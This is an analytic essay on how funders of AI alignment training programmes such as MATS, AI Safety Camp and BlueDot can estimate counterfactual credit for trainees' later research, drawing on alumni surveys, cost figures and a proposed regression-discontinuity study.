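# How much of an alignment researcher's later work can the funder of their training claim?

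## What training funders pay for and what they would like to claim

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to find out when they don't. Some work on interpretability, which means looking inside neural networks to learn how they arrive at their outputs. Others test whether a model will deceive its developers, or design safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to get around them. Some projects are closer to physics. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes one in which Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford look for ways to make AI training more predictable. Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, government institutes, universities, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

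No standard degree leads into alignment research. Entrants often already know some machine learning, mathematics or software engineering, and learn the rest from a reading group, an online course or a fellowship with a mentor. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the example of Adam Kaufman, who joined a student reading group at Harvard, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, and then did a placement at Redwood through MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with established researchers. He took time off from his degree and has worked at Redwood since.

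Asya Bergal works for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, on the team that tries to bring more people into the field. In 2023 that team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked each for the four most important influences on their career. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and only 2% named MATS. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Bergal points out that this last figure is somewhat suspect because the funder ran the survey and found part of its sample through the organisations it was asking about. The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and far smaller than it is now.

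### Where the money goes

A training funder pays for a person's training in alignment research. The money can go to the trainee, the organisation that does the training, or a university.

The most visible training expense is the fellowship stipend. MATS (2026) offered each fellow in its autumn cohort $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel, for ten weeks in Berkeley or London. The stipend and computing budget alone come to roughly $30,000 per fellow. Funders also pay running costs, which include staff, offices, events and sometimes extra months for fellows whose projects are going well. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025) records $2,321,550 for extending the projects of a single MATS cohort. Running costs can grow very quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records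 a grant of $886,285 to Kairos, which supports student groups and now also runs a remote mentoring programme called SPAR. Kairos (2026) has since announced $50 million for two years from the same funder, which now has a new name.

Other money goes directly to individuals. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers master's degrees, doctorates, unpaid internships and independent study. Alexandra Souly used such a grant to leave her job as a software engineer at Microsoft and take a master's in machine learning at University College London; she later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu received one grant to spend a year moving from constitutional law into AI governance and another towards a doctorate at Cambridge. Robi Rahman's grant paid for four months of part-time study and internships.

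The main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and whose largest backer is the foundation Good Ventures. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Only part of that money pays for training. The 2026 figure includes $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research. The over $150 million that Bergal's team gave away in 2025 is a closer measure of spending on training, though it also paid for conferences, careers advice and shared offices.

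For years the other well-known funder was the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small early grants, many of them to individuals. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. Its busiest period may have been the sixteen months to April 2023, when it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, as Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported. The fund closed in 2026, and its parent, EA Funds, has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million and expects to make grants typically below $150,000. *Closing the LTFF* notes that few others made grants in AI safety when the outgoing managers began, whereas several funders now run large programmes of career transition grants. This matters for credit because a trainee with several possible backers depends less on any one of them.

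The total spent on training is hard to establish. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes, puts it at "at least $70 million". The audit also reports that Kairos raised $50 million and that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, raised $35 million. Together these sums exceed $70 million, but they don't give a spending total, because some of the money is for future years or for things other than training. Still, one team at one funder gave away $150 million in a year, so the true total is probably well above $70 million.

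### Five claims on one researcher

Funders like training because of what Bergal calls the multiplier effect. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of safety research, instead of spending that time on the research itself, might nearly double their own lifetime contribution. A funder who pays to train a hundred people can hope for the same effect on a larger scale. The argument holds only if the friend would not have entered the field otherwise.

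Published claims tend to start with a count of where trainees ended up. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a side project of some Stanford students. The project became MATS, which now takes around 100 fellows at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Kidd, the director of MATS, uses nearly the same figure when raising money for it, and adds that 10% of alumni from before 2025 have founded organisations or teams. Kairos has found about 80 people who took full-time safety jobs after its programmes. It considers a large fraction of these outcomes "predominantly attributable" to its own efforts, citing surveys before and after its programmes and the fact that many of these people had dealt with no other programme.

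All of these may be accurate as counts. An invented example shows the problem with using them to claim credit. Ines has a mathematics degree and wins a place on a fellowship that a philanthropic funder pays for. A researcher at an AI company mentors her for ten weeks. A safety team then hires her, and over the next three years she publishes four papers on detecting deception in language models.

The funder can point out that the fellowship would not have existed without its money. The programme chose the researcher from many applicants and found her a mentor, who suggested the problem she has worked on ever since. Her employer paid her salary and computing bills, and her university taught her the mathematics. All five have some grounds to claim that her four papers depended on them. If they all list the papers in their annual reports, each paper will be counted five times.

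Credit is at least as hard to divide in real careers. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In the account he gave Bergal, a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him stop worrying about money and a stable career. MATS gave him time to develop an agenda and find his first colleagues, and he is certain that Apollo would not exist without it. His mentor there, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to try, and philanthropists supplied the starting capital. Kidd reasonably lists Apollo among the achievements of MATS alumni, but the Long-Term Future Fund and the philanthropists could list it too.

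### Counterfactual credit

The usual way to limit such claims is to ask what would have happened if the funder had not paid. The funder's counterfactual credit is the difference between that and what did happen. If Ines would otherwise have gone to work at a bank and never thought about alignment again, the funder may get credit for most of her research career. If she would have taught herself machine learning in the evenings and joined the same team a year later, the funder gets credit for about a year of her work. If another fellowship would have taken her the same summer, the funder gets roughly no credit, however good her papers are.

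The comparison is between the world with the training and the world without it, so it has to include people other than Ines. Suppose that without her the safety team would have hired the runner-up, who would have written three and a half papers of the same quality. Then the funder has added only half a paper to that team's output, even if Ines would have worked at the bank without the training. Thomas-Walters turns this into a two-part test for a placement, which asks whether the trainee would have got the job without the programme and whether the employer could have found someone equally good. If the answer to either is yes, on this view, the programme has moved a person around without enlarging the field. This is a bit strict as a pass-or-fail test, because a trainee may start sooner or be slightly better than the runner-up, and either is worth something.

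Counterfactual credit alone does not get rid of the twenty papers. If the funder and the mentor were both indispensable, each has full counterfactual credit for the same work, and dividing that credit between them requires another rule. How much this matters depends on what the funder wants the number for.

If a funder is deciding on its next grant, it needs to know what its own money would change, given what everyone else is likely to do. If mentors and employers will contribute anyway, it matters little for this decision that they could claim the same papers. The funder doesn't yet know the outcome, so it has to average over all the people the extra money would add, including those who will go back to ordinary software jobs. Kidd's plans for 2026 included going from 100 fellows to 120 in the summer and winter cohorts. A funder can learn a good deal from past alumni about the first 100,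 but less about the other 20, who might not have been admitted at the old size.

Or the funder may want to judge grants it has already made, either to report to donors or to find out whether its staff choose well. Double counting matters here, because a donor who adds the funder's report to the programme's will count Ines twice. The outcomes are also known by then, so the funder may be tempted to report only the successes. Coefficient Giving's page on career grants profiles four past recipients, all of whom went on to relevant work, but a reader cannot tell from these how the other grants turned out. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. If that is right, a fair verdict on a set of past grants has to include all the disappointments. A good verdict also becomes less useful as circumstances change. The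 $250,000 grant of 2019 went to a tiny programme in a field with few other funders, so its success is weak evidence about a large grant to an established programme today.

### The estimate as a formula

For either purpose the estimate has the same parts. In words:

To calculate a funder's credited years, we multiply the number of extra entrants by the years each stays, then add the years gained by speed-up. We multiply that total by the share left after displacement and by the chance that no other funder would have paid. Finally, we add the value of any other funder's money that the grant freed.

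In symbols:

*C* = (*E* × *Y* + *S*) × *K* × *P* + *F*

- *C* is the funder's counterfactual credit, in years of alignment research.
- *E* is the number of trainees who would never have entered the field without the training.
- *Y* is the average number of years that such a person stays in it.
- *S* is the total time gained by trainees who would have entered anyway, but later.
- *K* is the share of the trainees' work that nobody else would have done in their place.
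- *P* is the probability that no other funder would have paid for the same training.
- *F* is the research that another funder bought with money this grant saved it, also in years.

The bracket covers the training's effect on the trainees themselves. Someone who would have entered the field at the same time anyway adds nothing to it. *S* is easy to overlook and may account for much of the effect. Julian Hazell, who had a career grant from Coefficient Giving and a governance fellowship before joining its staff, told Bergal that he would probably have found his way into AI governance regardless, but that the two made him useful much sooner. Bryce Cai, who also received a career grant, estimates that he would have moved into AI safety several months later without it. Both would count under *S*, and a funder who put them under *E* would be claiming their whole careers instead of only the time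 gained.

Because *K* and *P* multiply the bracket, a low value for either reduces every term in it. A programme could recruit dozens of people who had never heard of alignment and still earn little credit, if each of them took a job that an equally good candidate was about to accept. Using a single *K* for everybody is a simplification. Hobbhahn founded an organisation, and it is hard to name anyone he displaced, whereas Ines took an existing post for which others had surely applied. A year is also a crude unit, since some researchers achieve far more in a year than others. Weighting each year by the researcher's ability and the work's relevance to safety gives quality-adjusted research years, without changing the structure of the formula.

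Funders already consider *P* to some extent. Coefficient Giving says it wants to make career grants where its "funding would make a difference", and it may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from elsewhere. That rule screens out people who already have another offer, but not those who would have found one a month later, a group that presumably grows as more funders offer career grants.

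When another funder would have paid, the grant still has an effect because it frees that funder's money for other uses, and *F* is meant to capture this. Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding scheme that will distribute most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, is an unusually clear example. Funders there who want to back the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one of them pulls out, the others may well cover the gap, and the project goes ahead as before. In that case, the effect of the first funder's contribution is whatever the others do with the money they save, which could be funding more alignment research or something the first funder would never have chosen to support.

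## What the researcher would have done without the funding

To fill in the bracketed part of the formula, *E* × *Y* + *S*, we need some idea of what the trainees would have done without the funding. Suppose Ines stays in alignment research for six years after her fellowship. The table lists five ways her career might have gone if the funder had not paid, and how much research the funder could claim in each case. It leaves aside who else might have taken her job.

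| Without the funding, Ines would have | The funder can claim |
|---|---|
| never entered the field | 6 years |
| entered a year later | about 1 year |
| entered at the same time by another route | roughly nothing |
| trained in machine learning but worked on another subject | 6 years, adjusted for the value of the other work |
| done the same research at 80% of the quality | 1.2 years |

Even if Ines would never have entered the field without the funding, the funder's claim to all six years is still a forecast. Someone who entered alignment because of a fellowship may well leave sooner than someone who had been set on it since school, so the average stay of all alumni is probably too high for *Y*.

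If she would otherwise have entered the field a year later, the fellowship puts her a year ahead at every point in her career. So if she leaves on the same date either way, the funder has gained a year of work from an experienced researcher rather than a beginner. But perhaps she would have worked for six years whenever she started. Then the fellowship adds no research and only makes it happen a year earlier. That can still be worth a lot to someone who thinks, as Kidd argues in the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, that only a few years remain before AI can do most of what people can do.

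Without the funding, the researcher might have pursued a doctorate, a personal grant or a rival fellowship. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) quotes a fellow who would otherwise have gone to the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley or, failing that, continued a PhD. When a funder draws someone away from a rival fellowship, a place opens there for the next applicant, so the funder may still have a small effect.

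If a trainee would otherwise have learned machine learning at a university's expense and then worked on recommendation systems, the funder can't claim credit for the trainee's skill. But the funding still adds six years of research to the field by changing the trainee's subject, and that counts under *E*. The funder should claim less if the other work would also have helped with safety, as some academic research on neural networks does, and more if it would have done harm.

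A trainee might also have entered on the same day without the funding but done the same research less well. The funder gets no credit for this trainee if we count plain years. If we adjust for quality, six years at 80% of the quality are worth 4.8, so the funder can claim the other 1.2 years, which fit most naturally under *S*, as time gained.

A funder can't know which of these is true of a given trainee, so it has to put a probability on each. Say there is a 15% chance that Ines would never have entered, 35% that she would have entered a year later, 25% that she would have come by another route, 10% that she would have chosen another subject and 15% that she would have done the same work less well. If we ignore the value of the other subject, the funder can expect to claim about two of her six years. About three quarters of that comes from the possibilities that she would never have entered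 or would have chosen another subject, which have a combined probability of only 25%. If we move 15 points from "another route" to "never entered", the claim rises to 2.9 years, but a count of placements would be the same.

### Who else pays for machine learning

Machine learning skills are useful to many employers, which affects who will pay to teach them. In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which makes them more productive only at the firm that provides it. Becker argued that a firm in a competitive labour market has little reason to pay for general training, because a rival that paid nothing towards it can offer the worker a wage that matches the new skill. The worker therefore gets the benefit and has to bear the cost, typically by accepting low pay while learning.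 Firms will help to pay for specific training, because it doesn't raise the wage the worker could get elsewhere.

Most of what an alignment fellow learns is general in Becker's sense. Almost any technology company would pay for skill at running experiments on language models. Familiarity with one mentor's line of research is worth much less outside a few safety teams, but even that doesn't tie the fellow to a single employer.

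Fellows bear part of the cost of their training, as Becker would expect. Commenting on Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp, Kidd pointed out that many MATS fellows had or could easily have got highly paid industry jobs, and chose stipends of $30 to $50 an hour instead.

Companies pay for general training more often than the simple version of Becker's argument suggests. In the 1990s the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke developed one explanation, that an employer who trains people learns how good they are before its rivals do and can try to keep the best. AI companies have an interest in doing so. OpenAI gave engineers from software, medicine, physics and child development three months of mentoring in machine learning (OpenAI, 2019). Their final projects ranged from sentiment analysis to medical uses. By 2026 Anthropic was running a fellowship in safety research,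 one of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit.

Universities and governments pay for doctorates. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship is worth $53,000 a year by Holton and Yagudin's figures, and universities often add to it. WASP, a Swedish doctoral programme in AI and autonomous systems, has reported on 236 of its graduates, of whom 62% were in industry and 35% in academia. That is roughly what one would expect if the skill is general.

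Many alignment trainees would have learned machine learning anyway, and many had already learned it before a philanthropist paid for anything. MATS told applicants for winter 2023–24 that its ideal candidate had done technical research at a postgraduate level. Of those it accepted, 28% had a PhD or were working towards one, and 40% got full marks on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. For people like these, a programme can mainly change what they work on, and how soon and how well they start. Similarly, if a funder pays for the doctorate of someone who could have taken a university stipend, the student would have done a doctorate anyway, and the funder's contribution is that the thesis is about the oversight of AI systems instead of something else.

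If funding changes which subject a researcher works on, the effect lasts only as long as they stay with that subject, and general skills make it easy to switch again. Among fellows who extended their projects after one 2024 MATS cohort, MATS found that 22% were in a PhD a few months later and another 6% were building their skills in industry jobs outside AI safety.

### The stipend and the programme

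A fellowship gives a trainee money as well as a mentor, colleagues and a desk. The money and the other support can have quite different effects, so a funder who provides only one should not claim the effect of both.

After the summer of 2023, when fellows received $40 an hour, MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour. 35% said they would have come for nothing, and the average among the rest was $3,486 a month. MATS and the charity that paid the stipends then cut the rate to $30 an hour, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni who answered. Rocket and colleagues report that the saving let MATS admit about 18 more people to a cohort of 63. At least for that cohort, then, the last $10 an hour had made very little difference to attendance.

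Rocket and colleagues add two cautions. Alumni already knew how valuable the programme had been to them, which an applicant can't know. And a survey of alumni can't include people who didn't take part because the stipend was too low. MATS heard of one person who decided against applying because of the lower rate. There may well have been others, particularly among people with children or without savings.

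When MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes again in 2024, 30% said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the audit. She thinks people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment without it, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the effect of its training.

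That is a reasonable suspicion, but willingness to come unpaid is weak evidence for it. Some of these alumni had savings or a job to go back to. They were also imagining a MATS that still provided housing, meals, an office and a mentor, and they may have been willing to come unpaid because they could get those things nowhere else. In the 2024 survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. We can conclude from the 30% figure only that the stipend did not decide whether these people came, not that they would have learned as much on their own.

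Even so, the stipend may have mattered to them in other ways. One alumnus who would have come without pay saw the stipend as a sign that the programme was serious about attracting serious people. Another was grateful for two months of having to think only about work, but mentioned food and logistics rather than the stipend.

### What MATS alumni report

MATS's 2024 survey is still the fullest account of what alumni think a programme did for them. It received answers from 72 people, 46% of those who took part between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Because more than half of the alumni didn't reply, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to about 90%, if all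 of them were.

Many respondents had published something since joining MATS, most commonly a post on the forum LessWrong. Asked how MATS had contributed, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. MATS gives no separate figures for the two answers, which matters because someone who chose "possibly" may think there was a one in ten chance that the publication depended on MATS.

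A further difficulty is that a paper somebody wrote at MATS, on a problem their mentor suggested, would not have existed without MATS, but that person might still have written another paper that summer. Even if all 78% had answered "probably", a funder would learn a lot about particular papers and not much about how many researchers the field would have had without MATS.

Speed-ups are closer to what the formula requires. In the same survey, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Another 8% said MATS had made the publication much higher in quality. If the first group gained nine months on average and the second three and a half, the average gain across all respondents is about a month and a half. The gain over a whole career could be larger or smaller than this gain on a single publication. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the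 research organisation Timaeus, thinks its research agenda would probably have existed without MATS, but more than a year later.

Of the alumni who told MATS about their job applications, only 8% said the program had contributed nothing to their progress, while 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could easily understand.

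A more direct question went to the fellows of winter 2023–24. At the start of the programme, before any of them could have been swayed by how it turned out, Rocket and colleagues asked what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. The most common answers were:

- alignment research on their own, without a mentor (24%)
- a job at a technology company, not on alignment (21%)
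- alignment research on their own, with a mentor (13%)
- taking classes (13%)

So up to 37% expected to be doing alignment research that winter anyway. Most of the eight who would have had a mentor were students, and some of them presumably meant a supervisor at their university. For this group, MATS can claim to have improved the work and perhaps sped it up, but it can hardly claim to have brought them into the field. One of them said, "I'd be doing similar research but more independently and with less mentorship." The 21% with ordinary technology jobs are better candidates for *E*, though the question was about only one winter, and somebody who would have spent it at a software company might have applied to another fellowship in the spring.

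These answers date from when the field had far fewer ways in. The 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit include several research fellowships, so a researcher who missed out on one would now presumably be more likely to join another. The older figures may therefore overstate what a funder can claim today.

Kidd wrote in 2026 that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis. For now, the newest figures come from an alumni survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. They appear in a set of 31 analyses, dated May 2026, that MATS used to plan its admissions for that autumn (MATS, 2026). The analyses are unsigned, but MATS's own staff almost certainly wrote them, because they draw on five cohorts of application records and mentors' private evaluations.

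MATS analysed 106 of the 123 responses. When alumni named how MATS had helped them, 32 chose greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The written summary beneath the table wrongly lists connections and résumés ahead of skill. The distinction matters to a funder because better skills add to the research that gets done, while a stronger résumé may only change who gets the job. But the difference between 32 and 30 is too small to settle which of the two matters more.

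The employment figures need more caution. In the latest cohort, 94% of respondents count as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced AI models. The categories clearly overlap, and it seems implausible that all 18 respondents worked at such companies. MATS treats the survey results as an upper bound, since successful alumni are more likely to respond. The analysis covers where alumni went and how they felt MATS had helped, but not what they would have done without it.

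### Trainees who go into capabilities work

Because the skills are general, some trainees will use them for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful and may not make them safer. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was in this group.

MATS originally published a figure of 7%, based on five people. Two of them turned out not to have completed the programme in the period the survey covered, and another two had answered too late to be included. Including those two late answers would make the figure three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers 4.1% misleading because MATS also left out late answers from several other alumni.

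MATS also reports how the three people described their jobs. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which carries out the first and largest stage of building a language model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at the same company, and the third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety. Only the first is plainly capabilities work. The line between capabilities and safety work is also unclear for some alumni on safety teams at AI companies, who ticked both boxes.

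One would hope for a low figure, but alumni who left alignment for a pretraining team have little reason to answer a survey about their alignment careers. How the funder should count them again depends on what they would have done otherwise. If a pretraining engineer would have joined that team anyway, the training changed nothing. If the fellowship supplied the contacts that led to the job, a funder who thinks capabilities work is harmful should subtract that engineer's work from the total. To the same funder, a fellow who now works on safety but would otherwise have taken a capabilities job may be worth more than one who would have stayed at a bank. One of the winter 2023–24 fellows thought they would have taken a research engineering job at an AI lab, but admitted that this might not have been realistic.

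Even leaving capabilities work aside, some alumni doubted that the change had been for the better. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and put the chance that this was a good thing at less than 70%. Another found the experience slightly negative overall and felt that it had slowed their involvement in the field.

### Tracking people instead of asking them

AI Safety Camp puts people into small research teams for a few weeks, part-time and online. It has always spent far less than MATS and takes people at earlier stages. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 for an independent estimate of how many researchers the camp had produced. Sam Holton did the investigation. Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp, and the organisers could comment before publication.

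Holton and Yagudin searched for what 101 attendees of the fourth, fifth and sixth camps had published before and after attending. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing since, not counting the camp project itself or anything that grew out of it. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight of the 101 (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

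They also ran a survey, which drew 24 responses from the 249 people who had ever attended. Four respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp had converted nobody among those who didn't reply, the rate would be 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin gave most weight to the 7.9% and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

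The cost estimate divides the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year by the number of new researchers expected from 100 participants, which gives $12,000 to $30,000 each. This range assumes that more money brings better results, because it pairs the low budget with 5% of participants becoming researchers and the high budget with 10%. Without that assumption, the range is $6,000 to $60,000.

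Eight people in a hundred is believable, and Holton had expected to find almost nobody. But as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge, the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, and some of them would have started publishing within a few years anyway. Without a comparison group of similar people who didn't attend, nobody can tell how many of the eight would have done so.

The method can also miss people whom the camp did affect. Holton and Yagudin removed everyone with previous AI research, which left out any machine learning researchers who turned to alignment because of the camp. Such a change of subject is one of the most valuable effects a programme can have. They also left out engineers who help with research but never publish, and anyone who would have entered the field later without the camp.

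Kidd raised this last group in the comments. He wrote that much of MATS's effect comes from speeding up people who might have entered anyway, since training a researcher takes a long time and good mentors are scarce. He thought MATS should be compared with a world in which junior researchers apply for grants, move to a city with a research community and hope that a potential mentor answers their emails. One of the camp's organisers agreed with this comparison for MATS but said it was quite wrong for the camp. Many of the camp's participants have jobs or degree courses and try out research in their spare time, and few were about to move anywhere. Holton agreed that the two programmes serve people at different stages and that one can't simply compare their costs per researcher.

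I think they were all correct about their own programmes, and a funder can draw a practical lesson from it.

Cost per new entrant is a good measure for a programme like the camp, which mostly reaches people who haven't yet committed to the field. For MATS, it would leave out most of the benefit, so a funder would do better to ask how many months each fellow gained.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* tries to distinguish people who entered AI safety because of its introductory course from those the course helped to find useful roles sooner. BlueDot offered places to 342 people, at a cost of about £440 each. It judged from their applications that 18 already worked on AI safety, and when it looked them up later, 123 did. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written that they wanted to work in the field when they applied, and 20 had shown no such interest. BlueDot believes that most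 of the 20 would not have entered without the course and that the 85 found useful roles sooner because of it.

The course cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers and £7,500 for each of the 20. A funder who counted all 105 as new entrants would therefore make the course look five times as effective at recruiting people. The 20 are also about 6% of the 342, which is within the range that Holton and Yagudin gave for the camp. A plan from before the course is better evidence than a memory from after it, but plans also change for reasons other than the course. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some people with no interest in AI safety at the start of 2022 would surely have become interested by the end of 2023 anyway. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course, has since written that its organisers can never know which steps people took because of it, since participants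 were already interested when they signed up.

ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps on AI safety, published an impact assessment in 2026, prompted by Thomas-Walters's audit. According to ML4Good's comment on the audit, the assessment gives the survey's response rate, an estimate for the people who didn't respond and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good also chose its measures of success before it surveyed its alumni, so it couldn't pick whichever ones the results favoured. It had no comparison group, but hopes to have one for its next cohort. Until then, its cost per outcome will count outcomes that people would have reached without a bootcamp. There may be many of these, because ML4Good selects applicants largely for their motivation to work in the field.

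### Why self-reports mislead in both directions

Alumni may give a programme too much credit for several reasons. Those who did well are more likely to reply to a survey, and they may feel grateful or hope for another grant or reference from the people asking. People also like to describe their careers as having a turning point, and a fellowship is an easy one to choose. Several programmes may also survey the same person. One AI Safety Camp alumnus reported also taking a BlueDot course, doing two rounds of MATS and receiving a grant for independent research, and could honestly call each of them essential.

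Alumni can also give a fellowship too little credit. They rarely know why an employer chose them, so they can't tell whether they would have got the job without the fellowship on their résumé. They may remember their own determination better than a five-minute introduction. And people tend to be optimistic about plans they never had to carry out. A fellow who says "I would have done independent research" is imagining that it would have gone well. One MATS alumnus who tried it found it gruelling and lonely, and doubted they would have stayed as committed without the people they met at MATS. Another had applied for AI safety jobs for years without finding one that fitted their circumstances. Some of the eight people who told Arb that they were already heading for alignment research when they joined the camp might not have gone into it without the camp.

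Survey answers probably overstate, on balance, how many people would never have entered the field without the funding. The camp's survey gave a rate of 17% and its publication records gave 8%, though the comparison is rough because the 17% represents only four people. The direction of the error is much harder to guess for speed-ups, because alumni have to estimate how long a search that never happened would have taken. Applicants whom a programme narrowly rejected did have to make that search, and their careers can show how long it took and how many gave up.

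## Comparing trainees with applicants who were narrowly rejected

No AI safety training programme seems to have published a study of the applicants it rejected. Thomas-Walters looked for one at 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. She had no stake in any of them. She used AI to search for published results, then checked every figure against the programme's own page.

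| What the programme had done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| published a comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| chosen its measures of success before a cohort began | 0 |
| published a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| published the response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| published caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

Some of the most impressive figures had the least supporting evidence. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, an AI policy programme, gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. Neither has published a report on its results.

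Thomas-Walters also noticed that the organisations with the most money tended to share the fewest details. Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had paid for an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise funds, and that better-funded programmes had little incentive to do the same. He is probably right, which suggests that funders have been making large grants without asking for a public comparison.

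The data for this comparison already exist. According to Thomas-Walters, all 17 programmes reject most of their applicants, give them numerical scores and keep their contact details. In January 2024 Chris Clay, who had collected more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, publicly asked for someone to work out how many of them would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. As far as Thomas-Walters could tell, nobody has done it.

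### How the method works

Comparing everyone a programme admitted with everyone it rejected will make the programme look better than it is, because it chose the applicants it thought were best, and they would probably have done better even without the training. Regression discontinuity reduces this problem by comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. Suppose a programme marks applications out of 100 and admits everyone who gets at least 70. An applicant with 69 is probably about as able and determined as one with 70, but only the one with 70 gets the training.

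The study has four steps:

1. Collect the score that each applicant had when the programme made its decision.
2. Find the cutoff, and check that the chance of admission really does jump there.
3. Look up what each applicant is doing eighteen months after the decision. Thomas-Walters suggests counting those who work full-time on AI safety, with publications as a secondary measure.
4. Fit one line to the results of the rejected applicants and another to those of the admitted ones, and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

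Suppose that 75% of all admitted applicants to this invented programme and 30% of all rejected ones are in the field after eighteen months, a difference of 45 percentage points. But on both sides of the cutoff, applicants with higher scores are more likely to be in the field. The line for rejected applicants reaches 50% at the cutoff, and the line for admitted applicants starts there at 62%, so the estimated effect of admission is 12 points. Most of the other 33 points presumably reflect differences between the applicants that existed before the training.

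The estimate is wrong if something else changes at 70, or if staff raise their favourites from 69 to 70. Programmes also make exceptions, so some people below the cutoff get in and some above it don't. A "fuzzy" version of the method allows for this by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of admission. If the chance of admission rises from 20% to 80% at the cutoff, a 12-point jump in the outcome implies that admission raises the outcome by 12 / 0.6 = 20 points for those whose place depended on the cutoff.

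Most of the outcomes are visible on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study doesn't depend on who answers a survey. But it needs a proper basis for using the scores, because applicants supplied their information for a different purpose. Thomas-Walters recommends removing names before the analysis, and either asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legitimate interest.

A gap at eighteen months doesn't separate new entrants (*E*) from speed-ups (*S*), so a researcher has to compare the groups again later. If the gap is 12 points at eighteen months and 4 points after five years, about 4 in every 100 admitted applicants look like real additions, and the other 8 look like people who entered sooner than they would have. A 12-point gap that lasts a year is an average gain of 0.12 years, or about six weeks, per person admitted.

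This makes the method well suited to MATS, which aims mainly at speed. As Thomas-Walters pointed out to Kidd, anyone can observe how long fellows and rejected applicants take to find their first job.

### Applying it to MATS

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied to its summer 2026 round. Of these, 804 reached the final stage, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. For the largest track, which covers experimental work, language models graded each application on research skills (50% of the score), technical ability (35%) and soft skills (15%). Roughly the top 600 on this score reached the final stage, and others reached it by other routes. Mentors then chose among the people who had applied to work with them.

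The cutoff for the final stage is of little use for this comparison, even though a single number decides most cases, because crossing it hardly changes anyone's chance of a place. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that no mentor picked any of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who went through in the ordinary way. If neither the people just above a cutoff nor those just below it get the training, comparing them can't show what the training does.

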